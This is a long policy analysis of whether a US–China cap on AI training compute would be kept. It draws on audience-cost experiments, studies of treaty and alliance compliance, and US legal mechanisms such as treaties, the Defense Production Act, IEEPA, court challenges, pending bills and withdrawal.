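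These findings are mostly encouraging about getting China to accept a cap. Beijing could describe it as a way to protect the economy or as patience before a later victory, and would find this easier if Washington had not tried to force the cap through threats. The findings are less encouraging about China keeping a cap, since a government that can justify restraint in such different ways could probably justify ending it too.

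### Whether Chinese disapproval costs anything

Li and Chen use the political scientist Jessica Weeks's three conditions for audience costs in an autocracy. Citizens must dislike it when the leader backs down, they must be able to punish the leader, and foreigners must be able to see this. Their experiments support the first condition far better than the other two.

Li and Chen asked the critics in their first survey wave what they would do. About 52% said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% would write comments and 24% would do nothing. Li and Chen argue that leaders watch social media closely because online anger can turn into street protest. That is plausible for a humiliating retreat in the East China Sea, but street protests seem unlikely over a laboratory training too large a model. Forwarding a post is also far less serious for a leader than removal from office.

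The people best placed to punish a Chinese leader are inside the Communist Party, and party members were more forgiving than other respondents in the 2014 surveys. Across all the empty threats, disapproval rose by 6.3 points among party members and 11 points among everyone else. The party sample was small, though, and consisted of ordinary members of an online panel, none of them near the Politburo.

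There is some evidence that foreign experts take Chinese public opinion seriously. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports on a survey that asked experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries about an imaginary crisis involving China. When the crisis took place behind closed doors, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When the scenario included Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. Beijing could try to use this in negotiations by announcing a cap prominently at home, although the same experts might doubt that a promise of restraint would stir up the public as a territorial claim does.

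Respondents may also hide what they think. Li and Chen reply that survey researchers in China routinely ask about more sensitive subjects, including corruption, and that about 41% of their 2014 sample openly disapproved of what the government did. Weiss and Dafoe examine in their appendix whether self-censorship weakened their effects. Comparing randomly assigned groups removes only some of the bias. Suppose 30% truly disapprove when the government stays out and 45% when it breaks its word, but a third of critics in both groups keep quiet. The survey would then show 20% and 30%, so a real gap of 15 points would look like 10. Fear could therefore make the Chinese penalty for breaking a promise look smaller than it is. But people who are afraid to tell a pollster that they disapprove are also unlikely to punish the government.

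### What people think of AI

The Chinese and American publics differ more in their attitudes to AI than in their reactions to broken threats. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. She warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors criticism and has dismantled the groups that might organise it.

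The KPMG question is not about limits on AI. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still want a ceiling on the largest training runs, and the Americans outside the 35% include people who were undecided or thought the two sides balanced. Still, if Chaudoin is right that people judge the policy more than the promise, an American president who broke a cap would face more voters already uneasy about AI. A Chinese leader would have less to fear even if the breach became public, because most Chinese citizens tell pollsters that they like AI.

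### A breach that few people notice

The researchers in these experiments tell every respondent about the broken promise. Potter and Baum (2010), like Slantchev, link audience costs to a free press in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*. Even where the press is free, a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP is less newsworthy than an invasion.

If one American in five heard about a forbidden run and reacted as strongly as Levy's respondents, the president's approval would fall by about 2.4 points (0.2 × 12). If half of those people accepted his claim that China had cheated first, the fall would be about 1.2 points, which an ordinary opinion poll could not reliably detect. In China, if one adult in fifty heard about a run, the 8.7-point effect from the peacekeeping story would shrink to less than 0.2 points.

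Most of the political punishment for a hidden breach would have to come from the few people who follow the subject. In the United States these include members of congressional committees, specialist reporters and companies that had obeyed the cap while a competitor did not. Ordinary survey samples reveal little about them. But in one experiment, 95 senior American policymakers became less willing to join an international agreement as the prospect of defection rose, whether or not the agreement had formal penalties. Such caution helps before a president signs, when officials can still refuse to promise what they doubt the country will deliver.

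## Statistical studies of which governments keep agreements

Statistical studies examine what governments actually did, using records of alliances, wars and treaties that go back to the early nineteenth century, while survey experiments record how people react to a broken promise in a story. Most of the statistical studies compare democracies with other states, which makes them more relevant than the experiments to comparing the United States and China. Their results conflict, largely because they measure reliability in different ways.

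### How long alliances last

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that military alliances between two democracies lasted longer than those between two non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. The study tested an old suspicion that democracies make poor partners because their leaders have to follow shifting public opinion. Gaubatz attributes the longer alliances to the values and institutions of liberal democracies.

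An agreement between the United States and China would pair a democracy with a non-democracy, so Gaubatz's result is no reason to expect it to last unusually long. Duration is also a loose measure of reliability. China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year alliance in 1950. Their troops fought each other on the Ussuri River in 1969, yet the treaty stayed in force until 1980 and would count as long-lived in a study of duration. A compute cap could likewise stay in force while both sides cheated, because neither wanted the blame for ending it.

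### Whether allies fight when war comes

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that allies kept their commitments about 75% of the time once a war had started. Earlier research had put the figure at about 25%. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, attributed the difference to how earlier researchers had counted broken commitments. Many alliance treaties apply only in stated circumstances, such as an attack by a named enemy, and an ally that stays out of any other war has not broken the treaty.

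In Leeds's data, democracies broke their promises less often than other states. But major powers broke theirs more often than minor ones, and both parties to a compute cap would be major powers. Her data also cover wars only through 1944, five years before the People's Republic of China was founded.

The 75% probably understates how reliable alliances were, because aggressors choose whom to attack. Suppose that of 100 alliances, 80 are firm and would always be honored, and 20 are shaky and would be honored half the time. If every alliance faced a war, 90% would hold. But if aggressors attack only 5% of the firm ones and half of the shaky ones, there will be 14 wars, and allies will keep their word in 9 of them, or 64%. No aggressor chooses when a compute cap comes under strain, so the 75% isn't evidence that a cap would be kept more often or less often than that.

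Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether countries dropped their alliances after a new leader took power with support from different domestic groups than the old one, as when a labour party replaces a business party. Democracies go through such changes more often, but the changes did less damage to their alliances than to those of non-democracies.

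For the reference cap, this means Washington would face a modest risk at every presidential election, while Beijing would face a larger one that rarely arises, since China's next leader will almost certainly come from the same party. The finding may overstate Washington's reliability, because both American parties have supported the country's main alliances for most of the period since 1945, but they might not both support a limit on American companies.

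### Evidence against the democratic advantage

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, think that researchers who study how long alliances last misinterpret their results. States write alliances down to make their promises more believable. A treaty therefore helps a government more when others doubt its informal promises, and such a government has more reason to keep the treaty in force. Democracies' alliances might last long because democracies need formal commitments more than other states do.

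Gartzke and Gleditsch measured whether states intervened in their allies' wars and found democracies less reliable. They give two reasons why the informal promises of democracies may be weak. Most voters won't spend the time needed to follow policy, so organised groups with a direct stake have more influence over it. Elections also bring in governments that want to reward different people. If Gartzke and Gleditsch are right, the unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen is the kind of promise that democracies are worst at keeping.

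That seems to contradict Leeds, but both results can be true. Among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to promise only consultation, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit the cases in which members had to fight. A democracy that promises less can stay out of more wars and still break fewer promises. The United States might likewise insist on a narrow, detailed cap and then keep to its text, leaving China with less than it had hoped for but few grounds for complaint.

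Fearon's hypothesis that democratic leaders can make more believable threats has also fared badly. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the datasets most often used to support it. These contained few threats of any kind and few successful democratic ones, and their outcome variables did not properly measure whether a threat had worked. Using a dataset made up only of threats, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. Still, a government can believe a threat and decide to resist it, so the success rate is an imperfect measure of credibility.

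Some of the trouble may come from treating all democracies alike. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that a free press made empty threats politically damaging only when there was also a strong opposition.

### States that would have complied anyway

Governments mostly sign agreements to do what they already meant to do, a problem Chayes and Chayes raised that affects all of these comparisons. The clearest debate about this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade, for instance by refusing to let importers buy foreign currency. This commitment resembles a compute cap more than an alliance does, because it is a promise of restraint that affects private business year after year.

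In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states which had accepted Article VIII were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than states which had not, after controlling for measurable differences such as economic growth. She also found that democracies were less likely to comply than other states, which counts against the view that elections make governments' promises more reliable. A plausible reason for the lower compliance is that elected governments find it harder to refuse industries that want protection.

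Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. An invented example shows how such a gap could arise even if the treaty did nothing:

| Kind of state | Number of states | How many sign | Share with restrictions, signed or not |
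|---|---|---|---|
| Wants open markets | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Does not | 50 | 5 | 80% |

In this example, 27% of the signatories have restrictions, compared with 69% of the non-signatories, although signing changed nobody's behaviour. A statistician who could measure each state's attitude to open markets would control for it and find that signing had no effect. But attitudes are hard to measure, and von Stein suspected this was true of how much governments valued sound policy or good standing in the Fund.

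The signatories' history supported her suspicion. The share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. In those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The IMF's practice helps explain this, since its staff usually pressed a member to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept the obligation.

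To correct for what she could not measure, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and one for whether a non-signatory does. In simplified form:

tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

The terms u and e stand for unmeasured factors. If they are unrelated, an ordinary regression gives a fair estimate of the treaty's effect. If the factors that raise u also lower e, the estimate includes their effect as well as the treaty's. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e, which can range from −1 to 1, at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second figure could have been due to chance. She concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

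Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and restrain them, so evidence of selection does not rule out restraint. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and argued that selection explains little of the difference between her estimates and Simmons's. The size of the treaty effect remains in dispute, but both sides agree that selection is a problem.

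Selection helps a negotiator if he can observe it. The IMF looked at a country's actual restrictions before asking it to sign, and Washington and Beijing could similarly require each other to register clusters and admit trial inspections before a cap took effect. Such a test calls for some caution, because in Von Stein's data countries behaved best in the year they signed, and the share with restrictions rose somewhat about two years later.

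### How long American agreements last

The United States can make a binding agreement as a treaty or as an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) used survival analysis to compare how long the two kinds last. It covered agreements concluded from 1982 to 2012 and treated each one as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Treaties lasted longer, even after controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties held the White House and Congress.

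Taken at face value, this is a reason to put a compute cap before the Senate. But Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, notes that agreements Congress approves after they are negotiated may last about as long as treaties. The short-lived agreements tend to be those that presidents conclude under authority Congress gave in advance. If so, approval by simple majorities in both chambers might give a cap much of a treaty's durability. The evidence is thin because Congress has approved few agreements this way.

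Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counts every agreement that leaves the list as a failure, although governments often intend an agreement to expire. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons left the list after running its planned fifteen years. The reference cap would likewise leave it when its ten years ended, even if both countries had fully complied.

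Koremenos studied 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Governments were more likely to set an end date when they could not predict how an agreement's benefits would change. American executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to cover such uncertain matters, so an agreement's short life may result from its subject rather than its legal form.

Her best example is coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. A limited term settled the dispute, because everyone could accept the shares for a few years and then renegotiate. Between the agreements of 1962 and 1983, Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, and cooperation continued throughout.

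Computing power changes faster than coffee harvests, so a ten-year ceiling fixed in FLOP might be harder to sustain than a series of shorter agreements, each with a new ceiling. But at each renewal, either government could leave without violating the agreement, and the Senate or Congress would have another vote if the cap needed their approval.

### Averages and two particular countries

Even a well-established difference between the averages for democracies and autocracies would be only weak evidence about a particular pair of states. Suppose democracies keep 80% of their promises on average and autocracies 70%, with individual countries typically varying by about 15 points around their group's average. A randomly chosen democracy would then be more reliable than a randomly chosen autocracy only about two times in three.

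China is also an unusual autocracy. The non-democracies in alliance data include monarchies, military juntas and Soviet satellites, and few had a ruling party as large or as long established as China's. China adds little to the data because its only mutual defence treaty still in force is with North Korea.

Alliances differ from a compute cap in ways that weaken the comparison for both countries. Allies usually share an enemy and want each other to be strong, whereas China and the United States would be limiting their main rival, and each would gain from a breach it could hide. Armies also answer to the government that signs an alliance, but most American AI chips belong to private firms.

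The American record has changed since these researchers collected their data. Nyarko's series stops in 2012 because the State Department published no separate lists for 2013 and 2014. By 2019, as Cohen recounts, the Trump administration had abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, and had announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States rejoined the Paris agreement under Biden in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. American policy changed each time the White House passed to a party with different supporters, a pattern that Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found to be weak in democracies.

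Most of these agreements had never gone to the Senate, which fits Nyarko's finding. But the Senate did approve the INF Treaty, in 1988. The treaty had no end date, and for its first thirteen years inspectors from each side visited the other's missile sites. The United States left it in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it.

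## How a compute cap would become binding in the United States

The American missiles covered by the INF Treaty belonged to the government, so presidents could carry out the treaty by giving orders to the armed forces. Private companies own most of the chips a compute cap would cover, and a president has no general power to make Google abandon a training run. Before a company with a cluster of 100,000 chips in Virginia had to obey the reference cap, the United States would need an agreement in a suitable legal form, a statute, an agency to write rules under that statute, and judges who let the rules stand.

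### Four forms of promise

A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with the SALT I freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. The president can also make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, or a pledge that is not legally binding.

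| Form | Votes | Usual delay between signing and taking effect | Legal force | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Ten months for New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia; often longer | Binds the United States abroad, but rarely binds companies without a further law | The president gives notice under the treaty's exit clause |
| Agreement approved by both houses | Majority in each, in practice 60 in the Senate | About four months for SALT I | Binds abroad; the approving law can also bind companies | The president can probably give notice, but only Congress can repeal the law |
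| Executive agreement | None | None | Binds abroad; at home it depends on powers the president already has | Any president can give notice |
| Non-binding pledge | None | None | None | Any president can drop it at any time |

An executive agreement still needs a legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department accepts three: an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II. No treaty or statute authorises a president to limit AI training through an agreement with another country, so he would have to rely on his own powers, which courts have never described in much detail. The Supreme Court has upheld some agreements made under those powers to settle financial claims against foreign governments. The State Department has also cited Article II alone for a security agreement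 with Ukraine and an agreement with Italy on classified information. Those two agreements deal largely with the government's own soldiers and files, while a limit on commercial training runs would go much further by restricting private companies.

### Counting the votes

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both houses. The Democratic caucus will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). In the House, Democrats have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

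Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which is more than a simple majority (The Rio Times, *Democrats Win Senate by Flipping Seven Seats*, 2026). The numbers below are based on every member voting.

| Step | Senate votes | House votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | None | 11 senators |
| Approval by both houses, or a law to carry out a treaty | 60 | 218 | 4 senators |
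| A law passed over the president's veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

The main advantage of sending a cap to both houses rather than approving it as a treaty is that four Republican senators are much easier to find than eleven. The president also has to submit a treaty to the Senate and ratify it after the vote, so Democrats could not bring a cap into force that way if President Trump did not want one. If he did, his support would probably win over some Republicans.

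The assumption that every Democrat would agree is generous, since some represent states that depend on data centres and others might refuse any bargain with Beijing. The 60-vote rule also stops bills with much wider support than a compute cap is likely to have. On 16 September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, and Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

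### Arms limits and reporting duties

A president who tried to avoid these votes could be constrained by 22 U.S.C. 2573, which dates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. It forbids action that would obligate the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorises the limit by law. SALT I went to both houses partly because of this provision.

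Whether the provision covers computing power is debatable. A commercial data centre is not an armament in any ordinary sense, and the reference cap limits how companies make AI models and does not mention weapons. But the cap would also apply to the Defense Department's clusters, and the armed forces increasingly depend on models that companies train. Negotiators could avoid the problem by exempting military clusters, but China would then have good reason to doubt that the cap limited anything important. A non-binding pledge would not fall under the provision, because it would not obligate the United States to do anything.

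Even if a president broke this law, a court might never rule on it, because judges usually refuse to hear suits in which members of Congress complain that the executive has bypassed them. Congress would instead have to respond by withholding money or declining to pass the laws the agreement needed.

Congress would probably at least learn of an agreement to cap compute, even if the president did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. Under a 2022 amendment, the secretary must report every month, include agreements that the president has signed but that have not yet taken effect, and describe the legal authority for each one. The State Department must also publish most of the texts within 120 days. These duties now extend to non-binding instruments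 that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on foreign policy. The president would struggle to argue that a promise to cap American AI did not meet that test.

The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also demand the text of a non-binding instrument. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee demanded the text of the arrangements for detaining deportees in El Salvador, and the secretary of state handed over the diplomatic notes.

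Two gaps matter for AI. Non-binding instruments that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority are exempt. The act also requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no such explicit duty for non-binding oral pledges. The unwritten understanding on military AI from Shenzhen could fall into either gap.

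### Why a signature is not enough

Even a treaty approved by 67 senators might not bind an American company unless Congress also passed a law to carry it out. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of other Mexicans in the same position. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the international ruling was not enforceable in American courts without legislation from Congress and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own.

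The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the judgment, but held that the treaties creating this duty were not "self-executing", meaning that they were not domestic law without an act of Congress. It also held that the president could not make them so by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August.

If a treaty said that "each party undertakes to prevent" training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and an American company exceeded that limit, the United States would be in breach towards China, but the company would have broken no American law. Even if negotiators wrote the cap as a direct rule for companies and the Senate approved it on that understanding, lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot itself create federal crimes or spend public money. The cap needs penalties and paid inspectors, so it needs implementing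 legislation, the domestic law that turns a treaty duty into rules for companies and citizens.

Congress also has to write that law clearly. Carol Anne Bond put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law's wording seemed broad enough to cover any toxic chemical, but in *Bond v. United States* (2014) all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six reasoned that Congress had not clearly said that the law covered local crimes, which the states normally handle.

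States and counties normally decide where companies may build data centres and on what terms, so a statute that simply copied the agreement's phrases would invite the kind of narrow reading that led the Supreme Court to overturn Bond's conviction. To bind the company in Virginia, Congress would have to write the reference cap's definitions and duties in its own words and give an agency the power and money to enforce them. Congress's constitutional authority to do this is fairly secure even without a treaty, because cloud computing is plainly interstate and foreign commerce.

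The agency would then write the detailed rules. It normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which often takes a year or more. Suppose the two presidents signed the treaty in March 2027 and it took effect ten months later, as New START did. If Congress then spent a year on the statute and the agency a year on the rule, the company would not have to comply until January 2030, two years into a ten-year agreement and a year into the next president's term.

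Congress could shorten this process considerably by approving the agreement and enacting the domestic rules in a single bill, and by letting the agency issue temporary rules immediately. A treaty can't be combined with its implementing law this way because the House has no part in approving treaties.

### What a president could do alone

A president who didn't want to wait would look for existing laws that already allowed him to act. Three come up most often.

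**The Defense Production Act** is a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its most useful part for a cap is the power to gather information, which lets the president require reports from any person and inspect their records and premises (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, and another president could use it to compile a register of large clusters. Mehra thinks Biden's order exceeded the law, because Congress passed the act to secure supplies of critical goods and the order had little to do with supply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, takes a less restrictive view and thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the act does not reach AI at all.

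Stopping a run would require the act's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The words are broad enough for a government lawyer to argue that telling the company how much of its cluster it may use for one model is an allocation of facilities. But Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, so few judges have had to interpret it. The act also restricts the use of these powers to control the general civilian market, unless the president finds that a material is scarce and essential to defence. The company would argue that holding back American AI under a deal with a military rival is the opposite of promoting national defence. The government would answer that a mutual limit makes the country safer, which is reasonable as policy, but the law's drafters were thinking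 of steel and aluminium shortages.

The act is also a weak basis for a ten-year promise because it keeps expiring. Its last long extension ran to September 2026. Early that month Trump signed a stopgap funding law, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extends. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the law runs only to 11 December 2026, so Congress renewed the act for about ten weeks. Trump used the act on 22 October to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Another short extension is the most likely outcome, but Mehra points out that Congress let the act lapse in 1990, and it was not in force during the Gulf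 War.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for American limits on selling chips to China. It covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, but generally not what an American company does with American chips at home. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export even if the buyer has a foreign parent. When a chip goes abroad, the Commerce Department can attach conditions to its licence, including on who may use it remotely. The American government therefore has more control over Nvidia chips in Malaysia than over the same chips in Virginia.

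**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (IEEPA) lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling left in place the powers to freeze property and prohibit transactions, which a president could still use to stop a Chinese firm from renting an American cluster.

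Using IEEPA against an American developer would be much harder, because both the threat and the property would be domestic. The government might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, since officials have long read "interest" broadly. After the tariff ruling, that argument would be a risky legal basis for a national cap.

| Law | Could it stop a training run by an American company at home? | What it reaches more easily |
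|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Possibly, through a little-used allocation power | Reports, inspections and a register of clusters |
| Export Control Reform Act | No | Chips sold abroad and conditions on their use |
| IEEPA | Very doubtful | Chinese customers, owners and investors |

The president can also give direct orders to government laboratories and write limits into federal contracts. With all these powers, he could find most large clusters and shut out Chinese users, but the biggest American training runs would remain legal unless the courts accepted the broadest reading of the Defense Production Act.

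### The likely lawsuits

A company that received an order under that act would probably comply under protest and go to court the same day. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would most likely do this if it resisted the order the Pentagon had threatened, since defying one is a crime. He adds that courts can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. If a judge suspended the order for five weeks, the 33-day run in the worked example could finish before the government could win the case.

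The company's best argument would be the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast power under an unclear statute. Rozenshtein describes the tariff ruling as applying the doctrine, although only three of the six justices in the majority joined that part of the reasoning. The doctrine could defeat a cap that relies on a 1950 law about industrial supplies, but it would do little against a cap that Congress set itself in a new statute.

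Inspections would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business won't let them in. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for warrants when an owner refuses a routine inspection, which offers a model for admitting foreign inspectors. A warrant would delay inspectors by days, which is tolerable if the agency already knows where the clusters are.

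Companies would also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The claim would be weak against the reference cap. The company in Virginia could still rent out its chips, serve customers with finished models and train smaller ones, and courts seldom find a taking when the owner keeps most of the uses of the property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned. A law that shut the cluster down completely would be more vulnerable. Giving inspectors access might lead to a separate claim. The court held in 2021 that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it, but it treated ordinary health and safety inspections differently. The usual remedy for either claim is money, so the government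 could lose and still enforce the cap.

The free-speech argument is the hardest to predict. A developer might argue that training a model involves editorial choices about what it will express, so a limit on training restricts speech. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the idea extends. The dispute he analyses was over a government demand that a company change what its model would and wouldn't do, whereas a FLOP ceiling applies regardless of the model's output. Courts are usually more tolerant of rules that don't depend on content. I expect the government would have to show that the limit served an important purpose and did not restrict far more than it needed to.

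### Bills in Congress

Neither house of Congress has voted on a bill that would cap compute, but two pending bills come close to a cap. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan 2026), a hostile commentary, describes their terms.

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in June, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers sites above 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment, and any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws on many subjects, including federal approval of AI products, electricity prices and a local veto over each site. It would limit the growth of American computing capacity but not the size of training jobs on existing clusters.

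The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is closer to the reference cap because it uses the same unit. It would pause all training and modification of AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the reference ceiling, and the 100,000-chip cluster would reach it in a little over three days. People who recklessly broke the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House version has 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and neither version has had a hearing.

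Both bills would bind American companies whatever China did, so neither would implement an agreement. They would also need Trump's signature or the votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for AI laws but calls the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Public opinion favours some limits. The firm cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

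The closest thing to a register is a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, with a Senate version from Ed Markey. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. At the power consumption implied by Epoch AI's count, 50 megawatts supports about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 44 days. A smaller cluster could reach the same total a few weeks later without appearing in the reports. Yearly reports would also arrive too late to stop a run.

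The data-centre bill that has gone furthest, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would make large data centres pay more of the cost of expanding the grid but would not limit their computing. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

Congress has been more willing to limit China's computing power than America's. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting out chips over the internet as an export. This would let the Commerce Department control foreign customers of American data centres, but not American developers who use them. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to block sales of advanced chips to China and would ban sales of the most powerful ones. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the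 Chip Wars* that Congress would still need veto-proof majorities to block a sale if the president was determined to allow it. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s, and none of roughly 300 attempts to use it has stopped a sale.

Congress might include an implementing law for a cap in the annual defence bill, which it has passed for 65 years in a row, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). But the provision could still be dropped. The Senate passed an earlier limit on chip exports, the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

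### Who could end the cap

The United States could leave a compute treaty much more quickly than it could join one. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the country would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Senate had approved that treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask for another vote. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case because they had no standing. The Supreme Court had already declined in 1979 to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. The justices could not agree on a reason, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution lets a president end a treaty alone, but every president since has acted as if it does.

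The Paris climate agreement shows that an exit clause can delay a country's withdrawal without ensuring that it complies. Barack Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and notice took another year to take effect, so Donald Trump announced his withdrawal in June 2017 but could not complete it until November 2020. His administration had stopped pursuing the American target long before then. A similar clause in a compute cap would keep the United States formally in the agreement for a while, even under a president who did not intend to enforce it.

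The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no such clause to slow Trump down. The Obama administration treated it as a set of political commitments, and a majority of senators opposed it, but they fell two votes short of the 60 needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote. Trump withdrew by announcement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

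On the day Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, Markey argued that the two leaders' promises would not bind later presidents, "which is why you need laws" (The Washington Times, 2023). He was promoting a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to a ten-year compute cap.

If Congress wrote the cap into a statute, companies would still face the cap and its penalties after a president left the agreement. Repeal would have to pass both houses and, under current rules, would need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could also forbid presidents to leave the agreement on their own. In 2023 it barred them from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has yet tested that restriction.

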